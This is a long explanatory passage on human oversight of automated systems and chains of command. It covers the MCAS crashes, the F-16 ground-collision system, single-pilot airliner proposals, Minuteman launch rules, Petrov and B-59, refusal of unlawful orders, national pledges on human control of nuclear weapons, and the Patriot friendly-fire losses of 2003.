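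Boeing's tests also left out much of what a crew would face. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the company had simulated the stabiliser's movement but not a failed sensor, which sets off other warnings. In both accidents, a false reading made one pilot's column shake almost from take-off, warning of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. The stabiliser stopped and started, whereas in a classic runaway it moves continuously. On older 737s, pulling back on the column stops the electric trim from moving the stabiliser the wrong way, but it did not stop MCAS. The Lion Air crew also had no name for what was happening, because Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual.

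The Lion Air captain countered the automatic nose-down trim more than 20 times with the trim switches. He then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much trimming it took to hold the nose up. The first officer made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived. On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew had met the same fault with a third pilot watching from the jump seat. They used the cutoff switches and landed safely.

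After the first accident, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of the cutoff procedure. The Ethiopian crew used it to stop MCAS, but the cutoff switches also disabled the pilots' electric trim, which was the easiest way to undo what the software had already done. That left only a hand wheel. The aircraft was flying very fast with the engines still near take-off power, and the air loads on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. Power to the stabiliser later came back on, MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived.

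The FAA cleared a redesigned system in November 2020. The software now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than a small amount. It activates once for each genuine steep-angle event instead of repeatedly, and it can't move the stabiliser so far that a pilot could no longer hold the nose up with the column. Pilots must also practise the failure in a simulator. The limits on repeated activation and stabiliser movement restore the crew's authority most directly, because they protect a pilot who hasn't yet worked out what is wrong, while the original design depended on a quick diagnosis.

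### A machine that overrules the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a task or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. A computer continuously predicts the aircraft's path and the path it would follow in a recovery, and compares both with a digital terrain map. If the recovery path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

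The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and earlier systems had annoyed them with so many warnings that they ignored or disabled the systems. In flight tests, pilots dived at terrain and pulled up at the last moment they found comfortable, usually a second or two before it was too late. The designers set the system to act after the moment when pilots had pulled up. An alert pilot has normally recovered by then, so an activation is good evidence that the pilot will not recover without help.

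The designers accepted a slightly smaller share of crashes prevented (d in the earlier formula) in return for very few false vetoes (f). A late recovery leaves little margin for an error in the map or the aircraft's position. An earlier recovery would have caused false vetoes on ordinary training flights, and pilots might have switched the system off, which would have reduced d to zero.

The pilot can also override the system by holding a paddle switch on the stick. Because he has to hold it, this veto is less likely to defeat a safety net meant to protect him. An unconscious pilot can't hold the switch, and a disoriented one could still override the system, but only by holding the switch deliberately while two arrowheads closing on his display showed that a recovery was near.

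By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots. These claims are better supported than most counts of accidents avoided, because flight data show the aircraft heading for the ground and the pilot doing nothing. In one recording from 2016, a student blacks out in a turn and his F-16 dives. His instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly calls to him to recover, but he can't hear, and the system pulls the aircraft out of the dive.

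MCAS and the F-16 system can both act against the pilot's input or without any. But the F-16 system acts briefly and rarely, and its pilots know about it and can stop it with one finger. It also activates when the aircraft would otherwise crash within seconds, so even a clumsy recovery is better than none. MCAS acted on a single false reading when the aircraft was in no danger.

### One pilot at the controls

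Manufacturers have proposed using automation to reduce the number of pilots at the controls. EASA's research covers two versions. In extended minimum crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one rests during cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies from departure to arrival. Patrick Ky, then the head of EASA, expected the cruise version to come first. Travel Radar's *EASA Hints at Relaxation of Single Pilot Commercial Operations* quotes him as saying of single-pilot operations, "I don't think we are there yet".

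Airbus has worked on the cruise version for the A350, and Dassault designed its Falcon 10X business jet with it in mind. They argue that workload is low in cruise, when two pilots mostly watch a stable aircraft. If the pilots could take turns sleeping properly, both might be more alert for the landing. Airlines could also fly some long routes with two pilots instead of three or four, which would lower costs and ease pilot shortages. Part of the technology already exists. In 2020, the FAA certified a Garmin system for small aircraft that chooses an airport and lands the plane when a passenger presses a button or the pilot stops responding.

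Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the Air Line Pilots Association in the United States, object to proposals to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise. They argue that a quiet cruise can turn into an emergency in seconds, as it did on Air France 447, and that a resting pilot would have to wake up, reach the cockpit and understand the situation while still groggy. They also say that a lone pilot has no colleague to catch errors, and that the proposals are meant to save money. The unions have their members' jobs to protect as well, but that doesn't weaken their argument about how little time a resting pilot would have.

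EASA commissioned several studies of flying with one pilot. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* covered flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, made a first survey of the hazards of having only one pilot for the whole flight. EASA's *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* examined how lone pilots coped with normal flights and system failures. It had too few participants to estimate how often a problem would occur, and its aim was only to find where problems might arise.

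In 2025, EASA concluded that, with today's cockpits, flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise could not be shown to be as safe as flying with two. It then turned to what more advanced cockpits could contribute. Judging by its May 2026 bulletin, EASA wants a flight attendant beside the remaining pilot when the other leaves to use the toilet, so it is unlikely to let a pilot fly alone for hours without strong evidence that this is safe.

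Incapacitation is the easiest risk to quantify. An FAA study cited in *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* estimated 0.058 medical incapacitations per 100,000 flight hours at US airlines, or 580 per billion. If two pilots share that risk equally, a lone pilot would be incapacitated about 290 times per billion hours. ICAO's target is no more than one fatal accident from this cause per billion hours. To meet it, an automatic system would have to land safely in all but about one in 290 cases. The real requirement is probably stricter, because second pilots deal with some milder cases that nobody reports.

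The system would also have to recognise when the pilot is incapacitated. If a monitor of heart rate, eye movement and control inputs raised a false alarm only once in 10,000 hours, there would still be about 345 false alarms for each real case at the rate above. The monitor could prompt the pilot to press a button before the aircraft diverted, a mechanical version of the two-communication rule. No certification standards for such monitors exist yet.

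The second pilot also does other work, and some of it is easier to replace.

| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lands if the other pilot collapses | Automatic diversion and landing | Has to work in bad weather and with other faults |
| Notices that a colleague is unwell | Sensors and prompts that need an answer | False alarms |
| Checks altitude, speed and settings | Software that compares them with the plan | May rely on the same faulty sensor as the autopilot |
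| Confirms which engine to shut down | A lock that compares the lever with engine data | Blocks a correct shutdown if the data are wrong |
| Questions a legal but unwise plan | A pilot on the ground | Sees less, and the link may fail |
| Restrains a colleague who means harm | Software that refuses dangerous commands | May refuse a necessary one |

Software could take over the routine checks most easily, and it would contradict a captain as readily as anyone else. The last row is the hardest to automate. A system that kept an airliner above the terrain could have stopped the descent of Germanwings 9525, but only if the co-pilot had no way to turn it off. The F-16's system has an override switch in case the computer is wrong, and a pilot who meant to crash could hold it down. Without such a switch, a crew with a false reading would depend on the software to detect its own mistake. The original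 MCAS could not do this because it relied on one sensor at a time.

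## Second keys and refused orders in military command

Nuclear forces apply the second-person check more strictly than airlines do. An airline pilot can pull the wrong lever before his colleague has agreed, but an officer in an American missile crew can't launch alone, because the equipment requires two people to operate it. This design follows the two-person rule, under which nobody may work alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch codes, and each person must be able to detect a wrong act by the other.

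### The steps of a Minuteman launch

The Minuteman III is the land-based missile of the US nuclear force. Officers who work with it described the launch procedure to Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* gives the sequence for an earlier model, the Minuteman II. Together they describe these steps:

1. The president gives the order, and the military sends it to the underground launch centres as a coded message.
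2. In each centre, two officers check that the message is authentic. Minuteman II crews then unlocked a small red safe that held two launch keys.
3. The crew uses a code to enable the missiles, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol.
4. The officers turn their keys at the same moment. In the Minuteman II centres the consoles were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys. On the Minuteman III, the crew has to turn three more switches at the same time.
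5. The key turn sends a launch vote to the missiles. They launch when a second vote arrives from another crew.

The Minuteman II launch sequence took less than five minutes. The missiles took another half hour to reach their targets, but nobody could recall them in flight, so any intervention had to come before launch.

Two officers in one room could conspire, an intruder could threaten them both, or they could both misread the same message. A second crew, miles away behind its own blast door, is harder to recruit or coerce and checks the message for itself. The second crew offers no protection if the message is authentic but the order is a mistake.

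Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996), other crews could also stop a launch. A crew that saw signs of a launch command but had no authenticated order had to start inhibiting the launch immediately. Normally at least two centres in a squadron had to be able to monitor and inhibit each missile. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could stop it, staff had to make the missile safe by hand.

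If only one crew voted to launch, the rules required a timer of at least 30 minutes on some missile systems and six hours on another, so that other crews had time to notice the vote and inhibit the launch. This implies that a lone vote could eventually take effect, presumably so that a single crew that survived an attack could still retaliate. A launch could therefore go ahead only if a second crew approved it or if no other crew inhibited it before the timer ran out.

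The power to inhibit a launch is also a risk, because one disloyal or frightened crew could block a launch the president had ordered. Wiese reports that several launch centres can together override a centre that tries this. A lone crew can therefore stop a rogue colleague, but not a launch that the other crews believe is authorised.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Engineers and historians call this the always/never requirement. Wiese's officers use "positive control" for the ability to launch on the president's order despite any obstacles, and "nuclear surety" for the ability to prevent a launch without that order. Most safeguards that serve one aim hinder the other.

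| Feature | Effect on an unauthorised launch | Effect on an authorised launch |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys | One officer can't send a vote | One officer who refuses blocks that crew's vote |
| Second vote | One crew can't launch at once | A second crew has to be working and willing |
| Inhibit command | Other crews can stop a lone vote | Several crews can override a lone objector |
| Launch aircraft | The rules deny it access to the missiles without authorisation | It can launch even if the underground crews can't or won't |

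Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the enabling code to eight zeros so that the code would not delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this.

Crew screening also serves both aims. According to Wiese, the Personnel Reliability Program removes people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force considers both unreliable. The second group includes anyone who might refuse a real order on grounds of conscience, so the programme makes the crews less likely to refuse.

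### What the crews don't check

Launch crews check whether an order is authentic but do not judge whether it is wise. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training as a Minuteman launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Its position was that a launch officer did not need to know. One argument for that view is that two people underground know far less about a crisis than the president does. Another is that a deterrent might not work if it depended on each crew's opinion of the order.

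The law doesn't require the president to get anyone's consent either. Presidents can consult the defence secretary and military commanders, and in a real crisis probably would. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in Richard Nixon's last weeks in office, later said that he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders. The evidence for this is largely his own recollection, and he had no legal power to stop an order.

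Senior officers can still refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that he would have declined to proceed if he had doubts about an order's legality. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he did not know exactly. The president could try to dismiss the commander and give the order to somebody else. Military lawyers also review the standing war plans in advance, so an order to carry one out would look lawful to the crews.

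### Should a second official have to agree?

Supporters of requiring a second official's agreement point out that everyone below the president works under a two-person rule. They argue that a president may be drunk, deranged or deceived, and that a mistaken order would then go ahead only if the second official made the same mistake. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, professors at Columbia University, proposed in 2018 that the defence secretary should certify that an order to use nuclear weapons first was valid, and that the attorney general should certify that it was legal. Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced bills that would forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and authorised the strike.

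Opponents of requiring a second official's consent first argue that there may be too little time to get it. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, leaving the president only a few minutes to decide. The second official might be asleep, out of contact or dead. An enemy might also gamble that one of the two would hesitate, and allies who rely on American protection might fear the same. Some lawyers add that Congress can't make the commander-in-chief's orders depend on an appointee's consent.

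The president chooses the defence secretary and can dismiss him, so the person holding the veto may have been picked for loyalty. This weakens the check but probably doesn't make it worthless, because if the secretary refused, the president would have to find a replacement willing to agree, and that would take time and alert more people.

Limiting the rule to first use answers much of the objection about time, since a president considering a first strike can usually wait an hour. It helps less with false alarms, the case that has come up most often in practice. A president who believed a false warning would think the country was already under attack, so the order would count as retaliation and would not need a second signature.

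### The submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US destroyers located the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual version of the story, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo and the political officer agreed, but Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent the rules also required, refused.

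US Navy logs document the pursuit, the charges and the surfacing that evening. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals it would use, but Soviet submariners later said it never reached them. Historians also accept that each of the four submarines on the mission carried one nuclear torpedo.

The evidence for the near-launch comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, whose account became widely known in 2002. He described stifling heat, men fainting and explosions all around. He said Savitsky, unable to reach Moscow, shouted that war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. According to Orlov, Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov's description of the consultation doesn't show who persuaded whom or how close Savitsky was to firing. Other veterans of the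 mission have questioned the account.

In a 1997 talk, a year before he died, Arkhipov said the most dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and gunfire, and the captain could easily have taken this for an attack. No known document shows that three officers had to vote. Veterans remembered different instructions on when they could use the torpedo, and some recalled vague spoken advice before they sailed.

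If Arkhipov did talk Savitsky out of firing, his position helped. He was the submarine brigade's chief of staff and equal in rank to the captain, so he faced little of the authority gradient that silenced the crew at Tenerife. He was also close enough to hear the order.

### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker south of Moscow that received the data, told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

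Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made the incident public in the 1990s and confirmed that the alarm was real and that Petrov had reported it as false. In later interviews, Petrov said that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. But the radars couldn't have detected the missiles until some minutes later, and he put the odds that an attack was under way at about even when he made the call.

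Petrov's job was to assess the warning for the people who advised the leadership. He had no authority over missiles and received no launch order to refuse. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started a war, because a launch needed confirmation from several systems. The mission had an interest in saying so, but analysts of the Soviet system have also doubted that the leadership would have launched on satellite data alone. Even so, relations with Washington were at their worst in years, and a report of an attack would have taken up some of the few minutes the leaders had.

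Petrov's case shows the value of a person who can doubt a sensor. He had information the computer did not use, such as his idea of what a first strike would look like, so his errors were partly independent of the machine's.

### How survival distorts the record

Both stories come from a world in which no nuclear war followed, so they can make such interventions look more common than they are. Suppose 100 countries each go through one such crisis. In 50 of them, an officer steps in and prevents war. In the other 50 nobody does, and war follows in 45, destroying all records. Historians have records from only the 55 surviving countries, 50 of which had an officer who stepped in. They conclude that officers step in about 91% of the time, although the true figure is 50%.

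Now suppose that war follows in only one of every ten crises in which nobody steps in. Ninety-five countries survive. In 50 of them, or 53%, an officer stepped in, which is close to the true rate of 50%. But 45 of those 50 would have avoided war even if he had not. Survivors therefore overestimate how often people step in if the crises were very dangerous, and how much it mattered if they were not. Nobody knows which applies to B-59 and the 1983 alarm.

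The record also provides no evidence about false vetoes. There has been no real nuclear attack for an officer to dismiss, so a habit of disbelieving warnings has looked right every time so far.

### Orders that a soldier must refuse

Outside nuclear command, the law gives every soldier a narrow veto. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a soldier charged with a war crime can cite a superior's order as a defense only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. US military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

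The duty to refuse covers only manifestly unlawful orders, because soldiers who had to settle every legal doubt before acting could hardly fight. In 1958 an Israeli court compared manifest illegality to a black flag flying over the order. It was trying border policemen who had killed nearly 50 villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956 as they came home from work, unaware of a new curfew. Officers in several neighbouring villages had received the same instructions but let people through, so some of those who had to act could see that the order was illegal.

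Refusing an unlawful order does not always stop others from carrying it out. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, some American soldiers declined to shoot, while others killed several hundred civilians. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw the bodies from above, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He then reported the killings by radio, and commanders ordered a halt. Thompson could intervene because he could see what was happening and had a helicopter and an armed crew.

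### Reasonable challenge

Most bad military decisions break no law that a soldier could cite. Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war, led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 that the government had based its policy on flawed intelligence and assessments that people should have challenged but did not. The Ministry of Defence responded with *The Good Operation*, a 2018 handbook that urges staff to offer "reasonable challenge" and leaders to welcome it.

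Under the guidance, a planner can challenge an assumption that looks weak, as cockpit training teaches crews to do, but has no veto, and the minister or commander still decides. The guidance faces the same obstacles as crew training, including rank and the wish not to seem disloyal. Airlines can watch crews in simulators, but an unspoken doubt at a policy meeting leaves almost no trace, so it is hard to know whether staff now speak up more.

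In March 2003, Admiral Sir Michael Boyce, the head of the British armed forces, asked for a clear assurance that invading Iraq would be lawful. The attorney general provided it within days, and the invasion went ahead. Boyce's demand forced the government to commit itself to a legal position, but nobody outside the government had to agree with it.

### If machines obeyed the commander directly

A leader who wants to do something illegal usually needs many people to carry it out. In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers to prevent Algerian independence. President de Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts ignored the generals' orders, and the revolt collapsed within days. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit, by their own later accounts, declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon failed.

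Machines that took orders directly from the top would remove these chances to refuse. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* (2012) that autonomous weapons could let dictators turn on their own people without fear that the troops would refuse. The argument applies to any system that replaces people between the order and the act, including software that plans operations or passes on commands. A US memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons so that AI respects the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). That update would guard against a machine that acts without orders, but not against an illegal order from the person at the top of the chain.

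However, subordinates often comply even when they could refuse. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland told his men that they were to shoot the Jews of a village, and that the older men could step out if they did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of some 500 stepped out at once, though more dropped out during the killing. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger seemingly dangerous electric shocks, up to the highest setting. Critics have found signs that many of them suspected a trick.

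Variations on Milgram's obedience experiment also support the other side. When two apparent fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. When someone else worked the switch and the participant only helped, 37 of 40 did. Refusal seems to depend on seeing others refuse and on being close to the harm. If a commander used obedient machines, both effects would be lost, because the few remaining staff would be further from the harm and have fewer colleagues to follow.

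Even rare refusals can block an order that needs many people. If an order needs ten people and each independently refuses one time in ten, it is carried out only about 35% of the time. This assumes that nobody can replace a person who refuses, but the Minuteman system is designed so that other crews and an aircraft can do the work of a crew that refuses.

Refusals can also protect an illegal act. When right-wing troops marched on Berlin in March 1920, army leaders declined to defend the elected government against them. The putsch failed four days later, after a general strike began and many civil servants refused to work for the new rulers. An obedient army would have served the lawful government better, so the effect of replacing soldiers with machines depends partly on who controls the machines. Designers could program a machine to reject some unlawful orders, and it might do so more consistently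 than frightened conscripts, provided the commander could not change the program.

### What nuclear states have promised

Nuclear states have made a narrower promise to keep people in control of nuclear use. The Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, collects their statements in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, but lists none from Israel or North Korea.

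| State | Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| Russia | Report to the same conference | People's involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" |
| China | Joint statement with the US, 2024; white paper, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; all relevant weapons systems |
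| United Kingdom | AI strategy, 2022 | Political control of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the US and UK, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| India | Statement to a disarmament conference, February 2026 | Decisions on nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Comment to the United Nations | Supports "meaningful human control" of decisions on use |

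India repeated its position at the United Nations in October 2026, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

These are national statements that governments can change, and attempts to turn them into a common rule have met resistance. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among those that voted against. Several of them were opposing a text close to their own stated policy. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The US delegation objected to a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards centralised global control of the technology, according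 to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Two meetings in late 2026 changed little. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), which the three leaders issued in Shenzhen on 19 November, promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI or human control. It also gives no time frame, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). On 4 December, the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear states had boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

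The Arms Control Association says that no agreed definitions or limits govern how AI may be used in nuclear operations. China and the United States agreed to keep people in control of "the decision", which would still allow machines to carry out a leader's order with no crew to turn a key. The American and French texts also cover executing the decision, which seems to require people further down the chain of command. None of the texts requires more than one person to agree. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, so his approval alone would satisfy the agreement. The article predicts that authoritarian leaders will be especially unwilling to hand that power to a machine.

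The promises also don't specify how much of a leader's information may come from software. If a program classified a reflection as a missile and recommended a response, a president with five minutes to decide would formally be in the loop, but his judgement would depend on the program's output. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns of automation bias under such pressure. He wants nuclear states to keep warning software physically disconnected from launch authority and to bar AI from selecting nuclear targets. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues instead that a president with only minutes might weigh the options and likely casualties more carefully with such a tool than without one. The tool could improve the choice between responses without reducing the danger of a false warning.

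The extent of AI use in nuclear operations is partly secret. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is giving it lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. Kimball quotes the head of US nuclear forces telling Congress in March 2026 that AI is now "integral" to the command's mission, for analysing large streams of data. Both accounts can be right, since such analysis could inform a launch decision without anyone classing it as nuclear AI.

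War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch and show that their whole system, people and software together, stays below it. Regulators treat nuclear power stations in much the same way. This approach avoids assuming that having a person in the loop makes a system safe. But no accidental nuclear launch has ever happened, so states would have to estimate the probability from models of secret systems, and rivals would have to trust one another's figures.

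Some leaders may also see an advantage in removing people. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz gave more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. In one version people decided whether to strike, and in the other an automated system did. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that with the automated threat, citizens were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would strike, and the politicians were about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position. A government could try to get this effect by bluffing, because its rivals can't check whether it has such a system, just as they can't check a promise that a person will decide.

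## Stopping a weapon that selects its own targets

An air-defence crew may have about a minute to work out whether a symbol on a screen is a missile heading for them. This is one reason engineers have long built air-defence weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. A weapon is autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it can select and attack a target without anybody approving the strike. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. An autonomous weapon need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

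Some of the best evidence on whether people can stop such a weapon comes from the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that entered service in 1984. In 2003 it shot down two friendly aircraft, and several inquiries examined what its operators could have done differently.

### From detection to impact

The table is based largely on *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which describes how a Patriot engagement unfolds. Hawley is a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the system for more than 35 years.

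| Stage | What the system does | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the engagement | Waits | Set the rules, the operating mode and the criteria for a hostile target |
| Detection | The radar finds an object and tracks it | Watch the track |
| Classification | The computer compares the object with the criteria and shows a symbol for it | Question the symbol, using information from elsewhere |
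| Decision, semi-automatic mode | Holds fire until a person authorises the shot | Approve |
| Decision, automatic mode | Fires unless a person halts the engagement | Veto |
| Flight | The missile flies to the target, using its own seeker near the end | Abort |

An abort is a veto that comes after launch. It is hard to use because the missile is already in flight and the people who just fired it have to conclude that they were wrong. The US Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from a nearby American aircraft carrier and narrowly missed another. According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, commanders saw the mistake coming too late to give the warning.

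People can often do more good at the classification stage, because every later choice depends on it. The control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An operator who has only a hostile-missile icon can check whether the rules allow her to fire at a missile, but not whether the object is one.

### Firing with consent and firing unless stopped

Researchers use "management by consent" to describe a weapon that fires only with a person's approval, and "management by exception" to describe one that fires unless a person vetoes it. These are levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

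The difference matters most when there are too many targets to check. Suppose 30 objects approach a base within two minutes and an operator needs 10 seconds to check each one, so she can check only 12. Under consent, the weapon never fires at the other 18, and some of them may hit the base. Under exception, it fires at all 18 unchecked, including any friendly aircraft among them. Three operators could check all 30, so the choice of mode matters less when there are enough trained people.

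Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested how supervisors cope with such loads by having 12 people search for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. The participants controlled the drones manually, approved the software's proposals, or could only veto them. For one group, the software was wrong 5% of the time. Participants performed clearly better when approving proposals than with either alternative, but the effects of approval on workload and trust varied with the number of drones and the software's accuracy.

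Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect missiles already in flight to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. The operators coped with 8 or 12 missiles, but with 16 their performance and their grasp of the situation became significantly worse. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

Automation can speed up decisions but also lead people to accept bad advice. In a targeting simulation with 18 participants, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found that reliable automation made decisions faster, but accuracy fell when its advice was wrong. When the software was usually right, a wrong recommendation about what to do reduced accuracy more than wrong information about the situation. These experiments were small and put no lives at risk, so they are better evidence of which arrangements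 cause problems than of how often real operators would approve a wrong shot.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space in an all-out war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are more objects it could misidentify. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to control each step. The Army then trusted the system more and reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, but the Army didn't act.

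On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. They sent a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen in the Tornado died instantly.

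The crew had followed their rules for self-defence, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). But the inquiry found several faults that had helped to mislead them:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types found around the world, so a descending Tornado could match them.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure.
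- The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the air traffic around them.

The IFF check was less independent of the computer than it looked. The computer had already counted the missing reply as evidence that the object was hostile, so a crew that relied on the same missing reply was mostly repeating the computer's classification. More operators at the same screen would probably have made the same error.

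If the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the original classification had been correct.

After the Tornado incident, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. The system then couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a chance to look again. This improvised step in effect required human approval for a weapon set to fire by itself.

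The arrangement failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. In Hawley's account, the officer had either never known or had forgotten that his order would give approval to fire.

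### What the reviews concluded

Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, which made up 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. Another Patriot wrongly tracked a third friendly jet, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, so the system shot down only about one flight in 20,000. Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a very low error rate per flight produced a high share of wrong engagements.

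The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board said the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it could not understand why nobody had fixed it. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let some operators' skills decline, including those needed to keep track of everything in the air.

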